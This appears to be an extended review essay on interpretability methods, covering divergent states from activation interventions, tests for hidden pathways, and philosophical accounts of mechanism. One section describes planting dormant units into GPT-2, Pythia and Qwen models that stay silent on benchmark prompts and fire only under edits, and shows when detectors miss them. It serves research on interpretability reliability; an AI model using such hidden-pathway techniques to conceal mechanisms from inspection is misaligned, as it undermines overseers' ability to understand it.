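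In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Satchel Grant and colleagues study divergent representations, which are internal states that an intervention produces but no natural input would. They begin with a case where the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If the source state is (1, 0) and the base state is (0, 1), copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the center. Many swaps stay inside. For example, a source of (0.5, 0) and a base of (0, 0.5) give (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the center. If the states fill the disc evenly, about 9.5 percent of random swaps end up outside it. Rotating the axes first, as DAS does, doesn't change that percentage, because rotation leaves the disc unchanged.

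Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between states in a set always produces another state in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. To meet this condition, a convex set (one without holes or dents) must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. By the same reasoning, swaps of a single learned subspace always produce natural states only if every natural value inside the subspace occurs with every natural value outside it, which is a demanding condition when states have hundreds of dimensions.

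By a strict standard, almost any edited state is divergent. The possible prompts are countable, so the natural states are separate points with gaps between them. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering with a difference of means, which adds the same vector at every position, almost surely produces states that no prompt can reproduce. So learning that a state is divergent isn't very informative. The researcher needs to know how far it is from the natural states and whether the difference affects her claim.

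Grant and colleagues measured how far edited states were from natural states for three common methods. The first adds the difference between two class means to a state. The second replaces the state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites states as combinations of a few learned features. The third is Boundless DAS, applied to the task with prices and bounds. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural states than a comparison set of natural states was. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

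### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if the later layers compute the same output with or without it. Suppose these layers use only the sign of a direction's value, and natural inputs give it the value 2 in short sentences and 5 in long ones. Copying the 5 into the activations for a short sentence creates a combination that natural inputs never produce, but the sign is still positive and the output stays the same. The divergence doesn't undermine the claim that this direction affects the output, but it could undermine a more detailed claim about how individual weights handle the value.

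Divergence is pernicious when it activates a dormant pathway, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They give an example small enough to work through. The state has four coordinates, and three units read it:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers A if its units sum to more than 0, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The mean of the A states minus the mean of the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this difference to each B state.

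| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patched states give the desired answer. The first does so entirely through unit 3, which is 0 for every natural state.

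As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the patched state back onto the region between the natural A states. The nearest point in that region is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0, so the answer goes back to B. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from the divergence. But the second patched state, which worked through unit 1 as a natural A state does, projects to the same point and also loses its effect. That point is the average of two natural A states, but it is not itself a natural state, and this network doesn't classify it as A. A swap that fails after projection may therefore have used the normal route.

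A hidden pathway can also change the output only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context value to the same network. When the context value is 0.9, the first patched state gives C, but no natural state gives C until the value exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only lower values would see nothing wrong. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

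### Training the swap to stay close

Grant and colleagues also try to reduce divergence during training, with a loss that Grant had introduced in *Model Alignment Search* (2025) for comparing networks. For each swap, they collect natural states that have the variable values the swapped state should have. If the swap should give "first pair matches" the value true and leave "second pair matches" false, they average the states from inputs where exactly that holds. They call this average the counterfactual latent vector, $h_{CL}$. The loss penalizes a swapped state $\hat h$ for being far from it or pointing in a different direction:

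$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

They add this to the usual DAS loss with an adjustable weight. On the price task, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA.

They then changed the loss to act only on the learned subspaces and used it in place of the DAS loss on a small classifier with ten classes. The distance along the two relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was above 99 percent with either loss. The new loss also helped when they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Over 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73 percent of the variation in IIA on the other group, and IIA tended to be lower when the distance was larger.

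This is a good reason to prefer the less divergent of two subspaces with equal IIA, but it doesn't show that either one uses the normal route. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. The target can also be poor. In the network with three units, the counterfactual latent vector for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network classifies as B. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) avoids simple averages by training a diffusion model on natural activations. The model can then move an edited state back among them. Like the loss, this method corrects the state at the site of the intervention and doesn't check what happens downstream.

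### Planting a pathway

A check for hidden pathways is hard to evaluate because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network work through one. Liu and Chen (2026) solve this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building the pathways themselves. They used four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". An intervention in the residual stream succeeds if the model then chooses the source's answer.

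To plant a pathway, Liu and Chen pick an MLP layer two or four layers after the site and add units that read its input at the last token. A unit that reads along direction $u$ has the activity

$$a = \max(0,\ u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the layer's input. They set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest reading on any benchmark prompt. If that reading is 3.0 and the margin is 0.2, the unit stays at 0 until an intervention pushes the reading above 3.2. The model's behavior on the benchmark is therefore unchanged. Beyond the threshold, the unit pushes the logits toward one of the answers, usually by about 3 for each standard deviation of overshoot.

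Each modified model has 24 such units. Half read directions along which natural states vary a lot, so an intervention can activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half read directions along which natural states hardly vary, as in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. There are four families of pathways:

| Family | How the pathway acts | Visible in single units |
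|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units write to the output directly | Yes |
| Hijack | The new units drive one existing neuron | Yes |
| Distributed | The new units drive 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | The new units drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range | No |

In the last family, every neuron has a value that it also takes on ordinary prompts, and only the combination is unnatural.

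Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off, so they can test whether either of two labels applies to an intervention. It is *pathway-dominated* if the pathways supply more than half of the logit difference in favor of its answer. It is a *wrong-mechanism success* if it succeeds with the pathways on and the answer flips when they are off. Suppose the logit difference is 4 with the pathways on. If it falls to 1.5 with them off, the pathways supplied 2.5, so the intervention is pathway-dominated, but the answer doesn't change. If it falls to −1, the answer flips and both labels apply.

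### What DAS does when there is a shortcut

Liu and Chen trained one-dimensional DAS on the modified models and tested it on separate pairs. They also trained a restricted version that could not use the site's 32 principal components or the direction that DAS finds in the unmodified model. If these excluded directions contain the genuine signal, any success of the restricted version must come from other directions. The table gives percentages for the three families that are visible in single units.

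| Model | DAS, pronouns: pathway-dominated | DAS, agreement: pathway-dominated | Restricted DAS, pronouns: success | Restricted DAS, pronouns: pathway-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 12–26 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 | 16–20 | 76–89 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 | 14–18 | 92–98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 | 8–10 | Nearly 100 |

The second, third and fifth columns are shares of the successes. On pronouns, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes depended mainly on planted pathways, even though the network's own mechanism was available. On agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways. It seems to use whichever route is easier to exploit. These figures show how a search behaves when a network contains a strong shortcut, but they can't be used to estimate how many networks contain one, because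 Liu and Chen chose the pathways' strength.

Restricted DAS works well as a warning on pronouns, but less well on agreement. In the Pythia models, it succeeded on 16 to 24 percent of agreement pairs, and only 20 to 51 percent of those successes were pathway-dominated. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the 32 excluded components, so a successful restricted search doesn't by itself prove that the network reached the answer by the wrong route.

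In GPT-2, Liu and Chen also added a penalty to the DAS loss based on how far the activations of later MLP layers are from those on natural inputs with the intended answer. On pronouns, the pathway-dominated share of DAS's successes fell from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The genuine route was evidently available to the search even without the penalty. With restricted DAS, the penalty lowered the number of successes, but at least 92 percent of the remaining ones were still pathway-dominated. So the penalty helps when there is a genuine route for the search to find. Liu and Chen compared searches with and without the penalty only in GPT-2, at one early site.

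### Distance at the site

The obvious way to check for a hidden pathway is to measure how far the edited state is from natural states. Liu and Chen tested this on successful interventions, since those are the ones a researcher would report. They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious.

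On pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states both had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the model and the family. The wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while the genuine route often needs a larger one. A researcher can't simply reverse the rule and treat closeness as a sign of the wrong mechanism, because on agreement in Pythia-6.9B the same distances had AUROCs of up to 0.62.

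The distances are better at finding pathway-dominated cases among all interventions, including failures, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for the visible families. They stop working when the researcher looks only at successes. Grant and colleagues proposed a more elaborate check, which adds the divergent part of the state to other natural states and tests whether the output changes. Its AUROC for successes ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

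These results matter for existing tools such as *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models. It flags a patched component whose state is unusually far from the average, allowing for how much each direction normally varies, and classifies the divergence as pernicious if the patch also has a substantial effect. But Liu and Chen's version of this distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82, and a genuine patch can easily be both far from the average and effective.

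### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks downstream. It has four steps:

1. Run natural prompts and record each later MLP neuron's range at the last token, separately for prompts with each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1 percent at either end.
2. Run the intervention and note the model's answer.
3. Run the intervention again, but clamp every later neuron to its range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the ones before.
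4. Measure how much of the logit difference in favor of the answer disappears, and divide it by the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts.

Suppose a neuron's activation lies between −0.2 and 1.5 on natural prompts where the model outputs "she", and an intervention that produces "she" drives it to 6. The test sets it back to 1.5, the top of its natural range. If the logit difference then falls from 5 to 1, and the median difference on natural prompts is 4, HPC is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the intervention leaves every later neuron within its natural range, the test changes nothing and HPC is 0. The researcher needs only the model and natural prompts, and doesn't have to know whether a hidden pathway exists.

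The table compares HPC with the distance to the nearest natural state. All figures are AUROCs for successful interventions, averaged over sites and planted pathways. For the last column, Liu and Chen first projected each later layer's activations onto nearby natural ones.

| Model and task | Visible pathways: distance | Visible pathways: HPC | In-range pathways: HPC | In-range pathways: HPC with projection |
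|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
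| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

HPC is much better than distance in every row for visible pathways, but the test was built to catch them. In the silent family, clamping a planted unit to its natural range sets it to 0, which is nearly the same operation that defined the label. HPC mostly does poorly on the in-range family, which is a fairer test. Projection helps in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but it is little or no better than guessing on pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen.

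The averages also make the test look somewhat better than it is. When Liu and Chen pooled the successes from all of GPT-2's pronoun experiments, the test's AUROC for visible pathways was 0.68 to 0.77. Rerunning one of those experiments on different hardware reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

The test clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses routes through attention. This is a serious gap because attention carries most of the learned effects that *Whose Effect Is It?* found at sites where whole-state patching has no effect. Clamping can also trigger changes in later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer often increases the effect of another, which partly makes up for the loss. The logit difference after clamping is therefore only an estimate of what the model would have done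 without the unnatural activity.

### Unmodified networks

Liu and Chen then ran the test on the original models, without planted pathways. They counted the successes with an HPC above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. They also included the Mary and John task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. For whole-state patching, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 percent of successes had an HPC above 1 in any model and task.

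Restricted DAS ought to be more likely to find hidden pathways. It succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of pairs in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task, when only the first principal component and the DAS direction were excluded. None of those 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold. Liu and Chen think the genuine signal is spread over many directions. That would fit the account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* better than hidden pathways would.

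The results for Qwen2.5-7B were different:

| Principal components excluded | Agreement: successes with HPC above 1 | Pronouns: successes with HPC above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 of 154 (32%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| 4 | 47 of 155 (30%) | 8 of 69 (12%) |
| 32 | 2 of 55 (4%) | 3 of 3 |

The cases in the first two rows all come from interventions on the last token in layer 20. At that site, 2 of 808 successes with ordinary DAS exceeded the threshold, and none did with whole-state patching or mean differences. The first two rows use the same sites and random seeds, so they are not independent evidence.

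Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, which seems right, because there is more than one way to read them. In these cases, the intervention drove normally active neurons outside their usual range. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how later components respond when an experimenter gradually changes the strength of an earlier signal. In four models, including the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, 68 of 81 components responded roughly in proportion to the signal over its natural range. If the neurons in Liu and Chen's cases behave similarly, an intervention that makes a signal unnaturally strong could push them out of range through their ordinary connections. The network would then be using its usual parts, but driving them harder than any natural input does.

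On agreement, the share of suspicious successes fell from about 30 percent to 4 percent as the exclusions blocked more of the genuine signal. This is also puzzling, because the share should rise if blocking that signal forces the search onto hidden pathways. On pronouns, only three successes were left to count. The candidates were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural states as whole-state patches at the same site, so distance would have helped to flag them, although it failed on the planted pathways.

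### What the test would have caught

A result of 0 out of 2,232 means little unless the test can detect hidden pathways. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the modified models. The threshold flagged 80 to 94 percent of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those that used in-range pathways.

If 1 percent of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B, about 22, had used pathways like the visible ones, the test would have detected about 20 of them. It found none, which is good evidence that such cases are rare on these tasks. The test is much less sensitive to in-range pathways. In the same model, it detected 1 of 346 successes that used them on pronouns and none of 836 on agreement. Even if all 2,232 successes had used in-range pathways, the test would probably have detected fewer than ten.

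The control covers only pathways of the kind and strength that Liu and Chen planted. A hidden pathway that changes the answer with a smaller logit difference than the typical natural one could stay below the threshold. All the interventions were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions than in the hidden activations of MLP layers, so the low rates can't be assumed to hold for directions trained inside an MLP.

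A researcher who clamps later layers can run the same control by planting a pathway in a copy of her network, training her subspace there, and counting how often the test catches interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. She should also plant an in-range pathway, because a detection rate based only on visible pathways would make her too confident in a negative result.

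## What passing the test says about being part of the mechanism

All of these checks address the same weakness, which is that the subspace was trained to pass the interchange test. Philosophers of science have long debated whether facts that an author used to build a theory (accommodated facts) support it less than facts the author did not use (predicted facts). The main answers apply well to trained subspaces. A separate debate, about what makes something part of a mechanism, affects what a researcher can conclude even from a trustworthy score.

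### Accommodation and prediction

John Worrall, in papers including *Prediction and Accommodation Revisited* (2014), argues that a fact scientists have known for centuries can still support a new theory, provided nobody needed the fact to construct it. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel. One of Worrall's examples is the wave theory of light, which doesn't fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can work out the wavelength by shining the light through two slits and measuring the spacing of the bright bands. For someone who already accepts the wave theory, this measurement is good evidence for that wavelength. But it doesn't support the theory, because the physicist would have inferred a different wavelength from a different spacing. The theory gains support when the same wavelength correctly predicts the result of another experiment.

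Training a subspace is like the two-slit measurement. The general hypothesis is that some direction at a site stores the variable, and training is used to find which one. If a researcher has other reasons to accept the general hypothesis, a good training score is evidence for the particular direction. The score is little evidence for the general hypothesis if the search would have found a high-scoring direction whether or not that hypothesis was true. To support the general hypothesis, she needs facts that the search didn't use. In the Mary and John task, one such fact is that the heads known to write the position signal write along the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream. On Worrall's view, this fact counts because the training loss didn't refer to those heads, and it would count even if they had been identified before the direction was found.

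In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) argue instead that successful prediction matters because it indicates that the method didn't overfit. They imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from some of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all the data. If they are fitting curves to measurements, a sufficiently complicated curve will pass through every point, errors included, and then predict new points badly. Penny's success is a sign that she avoided this. Annie has given no such sign, but if we know that she penalized complexity sensibly, we may have no reason to trust her curve less, especially since she had more data to work with.

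This is a good argument for testing subspaces on held-out pairs, but it addresses only overfitting to the sample. Hitchcock and Sober want theories that predict new data accurately. A subspace that works through a dormant pathway can also do this if the new data are the outputs of further swaps. Their attention to method is more useful here, because a reader who knows the loss, the number of sites searched and the scores on control tasks can judge a result much better than one who knows only the IIA.

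Deborah Mayo's account in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) fits the problem best. In her view, a result supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a severe test, one that would very probably have given a less favorable result if the hypothesis were false. A hypothesis can pass a severe test even if someone built it from the same data. Mayo gives the example of averaging the test scores of the students in a class. The resulting hypothesis about the average is certain to fit the scores, but they are still excellent evidence for it, because the calculation would have given a different answer if the average had been different.

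Severity depends on the claim, so one score can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Suppose a frozen direction gives the predicted answer on 475 of 500 held-out pairs. If its true success rate on such pairs were 90 percent or lower, it would score this high in fewer than one in a thousand tests. The test is therefore severe for the claim that the rate is above 90 percent. But even if the network didn't use the direction, the whole procedure, including the search that found it, might produce such a score more than half the time. In that case, the score would be weak evidence that the network uses the direction.

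### The rate of false passes

Invented figures show how much this rate matters. A flexible search and a restricted search each find a passing subspace in 95 percent of cases where the site holds a real part of the mechanism. Where the site holds no real part, the flexible search finds a passing subspace in 60 percent of cases and the restricted search in 10 percent.

| | Flexible search | Restricted search |
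|---|---|---|
| Passes where there is a real part | 95% | 95% |
| Passes where there is none | 60% | 10% |
| A pass multiplies the odds of a real part by | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| Probability after a pass, starting from 50% | 61% | 90% |
| Probability after a pass, starting from 20% | 28% | 70% |
| Probability after a failure, starting from 50% | 11% | 5% |

The two searches could produce the same IIA, so a reader can't tell from the score which column applies. With the flexible search, a failure is more informative than a pass, because it divides the odds by 8 while a pass multiplies them by only 1.6. These figures assume that the search finds 95 percent of the real parts, which a researcher would have to confirm on known cases.

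The rate of false passes is hard to measure because it requires sites in the trained network that don't carry the variable, and an untrained network is an imperfect substitute. Whole-state patching can help find better cases. A researcher can pick sites where copying the whole state has no effect, run her search there, and count how often the result passes the standard she uses elsewhere. *Whose Effect Is It?* found thousands of such sites where DAS still changed the output, though usually only slightly. If opposing signals cancel out at some sites, the count will include a few real parts of the mechanism and overstate the problem.

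Passing further checks raises the odds again, as long as the search didn't optimize for them. Suppose real parts pass a second check 80 percent of the time and spurious ones 20 percent. Passing it multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability that the flexible search found a real part from 61 to 86 percent. If the training loss had included that check, spurious subspaces might pass it 70 percent of the time, and the factor would fall to 1.1. We also can't multiply the factors when the same spurious subspaces tend to pass both checks. A dormant pathway that works for new names will probably work for new objects too, so passing the second test adds little evidence to passing the first.

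### How the illusory direction passes

We need to know what makes a pass false before we can count false passes. Craver and colleagues have revised mutual manipulability into four conditions that they consider jointly sufficient. Suppressing the part must change the usual output, stimulating it must produce the output, the part must be active when the input produces the output, and its activity must match across these experiments.

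In the network with three hidden neurons, the illusory direction halfway between the first two meets all four conditions. Swaps along it can suppress or produce an output, and its value changes with the input. The ranges match because each value a swap copies came from a natural input.

If the neurons are the parts, neither passes, because the first has no effect on the output and the second never varies on natural inputs. But if the direction is a single part and the value along it is its activity, it doesn't violate the matching condition.

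So the four conditions can't be sufficient for arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A neuroscientist can use them to decide whether a cell is relevant because she already knows that the cell is a single thing. They don't determine which combinations of cells count as one part, and DAS uses gradient descent to select those combinations.

The conditions are not necessary either, so failing them doesn't prove that something is irrelevant. In one example from Craver and colleagues, a surgeon removes one of a patient's kidneys and the other keeps the concentration of the blood plasma stable, although both kidneys normally regulate it. Similarly, GPT-2 small has backup name movers that take over when the usual ones stop working. Craver and colleagues' other example is the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle. The bicycle can't work without it, but pedaling doesn't change it. A network's weights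 are like the bracket because they stay the same for every prompt.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that a test without a necessary condition can never rule anything out. They point out that Craver's 2007 book used the original test to rule things out. Blood flow in the brain increases during cognitive tasks, but preventing the increase doesn't stop people from doing the tasks, so Craver concluded that blood flow isn't part of the mechanism. A researcher who wants to reject an illusory direction needs this kind of argument, which the newer conditions don't provide.

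### Causal betweenness and the choice of axes

Craver and colleagues treat these conditions as a way of detecting constitutive relevance, which they identify with causal betweenness. This means that the input must contribute to producing the part's activity, and that activity must contribute to producing the output. Interventions provide evidence of this process, but it must also occur without them. This requirement seems to exclude the illusory direction, because natural inputs affect the output only through the third neuron.

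Baumgartner and Casini find betweenness ambiguous. It could mean only that the part lies on a causal path, so that some change to the input affects the part and some change to the part affects the output. The illusory direction meets that standard. It could also mean that the part lies on an active route, so that a change to the input affects the output through the part. They show by example that Craver's conditions don't guarantee an active route. In the example, two intermediate variables lie on causal paths from the input to the output. The input affects one of these variables only under one background condition, and that variable affects the output only under two others. An experimenter who happens to run each experiment under a suitable condition will see all of them succeed, with matching values, even though no change to the input ever affects the output through that variable.

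Baumgartner and Casini's remedy is to hold the other variable fixed, keep the background stable, and check whether changing the input still changes the output. They don't discuss neural networks, but the illusory direction resembles their example, with two neurons in place of the different background conditions. If we hold the third neuron fixed and change the input, the output stays the same because there is no active route through the first two neurons.

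The same remedy gives the opposite result if we apply it to directions. We would hold fixed everything orthogonal to the illusory direction and let only the value along that direction change with the input. This is exactly the interchange intervention, and it changes the output completely. An interchange intervention is already a test for an active route, but its result depends on how we divide the state into the part being tested and the rest.

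Causal betweenness therefore excludes the illusory direction only if we have a reason to prefer the neurons as axes, and in the small network we have none. But in GPT-2, copying the MLP's whole state has the same effect whatever axes we choose inside it, so the finding that the whole layer lacks the direction's effect doesn't depend on that choice.

### Interventions that change more than one thing

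A further objection concerns the top-down half of Craver's test. Craver relied on James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on a cause affects the outcome only through that cause. An intervention is fat-handed if it also changes something else that affects the outcome. Baumgartner and other critics argue that nobody can ideally intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts. A mouse can't swim through a maze differently unless something inside it also changes, so whatever changes the swimming also changes a part directly. If they are right, no ideal intervention could show that changing the whole changes the part.

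Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, defends the test by dividing the phenomenon into stages. A component such as a mouse's hippocampus can be causally related to stages of the mouse's navigation, and the experiments detect these causal relations. Being part of the mechanism is still a non-causal relation between the component and the navigation as a whole. Craver and colleagues make a similar move when they treat a top-down experiment as an intervention on the input.

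Baumgartner and Casini reply that the second approach turns being part of a mechanism into ordinary causation. They start instead from the fact that one can't change a whole without changing its parts. In their No De-Coupling theory, a phenomenon's constituents are a minimal set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one of them, no matter how many more causes researchers discover.

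The original objection causes little trouble for research on networks. The researcher changes the prompt, which isn't made of hidden activations, so she never has to intervene on a whole to change its parts. She can also set one activation to an exact value and leave the others in its layer alone, which neuroscientists can't do in a brain. The No De-Coupling theory is harder to apply to networks because it requires the constituents to be parts of the phenomenon in space and time, whereas all the directions at a site are different descriptions of the same list of numbers.

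However, fat-handedness reappears inside the state. Swapping the illusory direction changes two neurons at once. Craver and colleagues say a fat-handed intervention is a problem when it changes two variables that could each independently be responsible for the effect. The swap has this problem if the variables are the neurons, because an experimenter could set each neuron separately and would find that the second one produces the whole effect. But if the variables are the direction and everything at right angles to it, the swap is clean because it changes only the direction.

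### Whether control is enough

One response is to accept that the result depends on the description. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, allow a researcher to translate a network's variables, which means re-describing them without losing information, as a rotation does. They count the network as implementing an algorithm if, after some permitted translation, interventions on the two have matching results. They hold that explaining a behavior means identifying what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would happen if things were different. With an algorithm that meets the condition, a researcher can answer every such question that can be posed in the algorithm's terms, and can change one variable without disturbing the rest. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what more anyone could demand if the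 goal were to explain one fixed behavior of one network.

Geiger and colleagues accept some odd consequences. One circuit in their paper solves the shapes puzzle by computing whether the first pair matches and, separately, working out the final answer from all four shapes. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but that can be recovered from the first pair's result and the final answer. Under a suitable translation, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that compares both pairs. Changing one of the algorithm's variables can then mean replacing several of the circuit's functions at once. Geiger and colleagues also accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem that, with unrestricted maps, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

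Geiger and colleagues avoid triviality by separating implementation from good explanation. A good explanation should help to predict what a network will do on untried inputs, after further training, and throughout a task whose limits may be vague. They imagine a child who can solve the matching puzzle with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she has learned the general algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, whatever we took to represent sameness represents at most the sameness of faces. The equivalent test for a subspace is to train it on one kind of input and check that it takes the right values on another. They expect this to work only if the subspace is native to the way the network operates, which they see as a partial reason to prefer linear maps.

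The requirement to generalize makes their position much more demanding, but it concerns only how widely the researcher's control extends. A dormant pathway would also meet the requirement if intervening on it worked in every context.

The alternative is to require that the network itself produce the effect. Makelov and colleagues take this view when they ask whether a subspace is faithful to the model's computation. The best argument for it comes from Craver and colleagues' definition of a mechanism, under which a mechanism is always for some particular thing a system does, such as a worm backing away from a touch. In the Mary and John task, GPT-2 completes ordinary sentences. If a layer contributes nothing to that, its response to a swap belongs to a different phenomenon, which is how GPT-2 behaves when someone edits its activations.

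*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* instead calls such pathways latent causal structure. That description is compatible with the argument, because a latent pathway is a fact about what the network could do, while constitutive relevance concerns what produces its actual behavior. Successful control therefore isn't enough to establish constitutive relevance. But a researcher who takes this view has to say which parts she starts from. Heads and MLPs are a reasonable choice because the architecture separates them. The residual stream has no such boundaries, so there she has to rely on what earlier components write and what later ones read.

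### When several explanations pass

A subspace that meets all these requirements may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could enumerate the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms on it. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether at least one is false, then requires both. The other checks separately for "only the first is true" and "only the second is true", then accepts either. Both had an IIA of 100 percent. In total, they found 159 ways of mapping one algorithm or the other onto the network with perfect IIA.

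They also searched in the opposite order, starting with circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates.

The number of perfect mappings grew with network size. The median network had 8 with two neurons per hidden layer and about 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues mapped the algorithms onto groups of neurons and did not train a rotation in any of these experiments. A method that also searches among directions has many more candidates.

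Their count of incompatible explanations includes pairs that place the same algorithm in different neurons, but both explanations could be true of a network that runs the algorithm in both places. Two different algorithms with perfect scores are harder to reconcile. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. It is unclear how far these results apply to language models, which learn many tasks at once and are too large for anyone to list every candidate explanation.

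Méloux and colleagues suggest that a researcher who wants only prediction and control may not need a unique explanation. In their view, being clear about the goal resolves the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and the developers of DAS. But whether the layer 8 MLP is part of the mechanism does not depend on the researcher's goal.

### How to word the claim

The table lists claims about a trained direction, from weakest to strongest. Each claim needs the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

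| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This direction can steer the output." | On held-out pairs, swaps give the predicted answer much more often than swaps along random directions. |
| "This direction can control this variable." | Swaps also work for new names, wordings and contexts, leave other variables alone, and succeed on pairs where rival variables predict a different answer. At least one of these tests played no part in training. |
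| "This direction lies at a site that the network uses." | Copying the whole state at the site changes the output in the predicted way. |
| "This direction carries the site's contribution." | On pairs that differ only in the variable, the learned effect is close to the whole-state effect. It survives the removal of any part that can't affect the output, and it doesn't depend on driving later components outside their natural range. |
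| "The network uses this direction for this variable." | When nobody intervenes, known components write the variable along the direction and later ones read it. The same search rarely passes at sites that the network doesn't use. |

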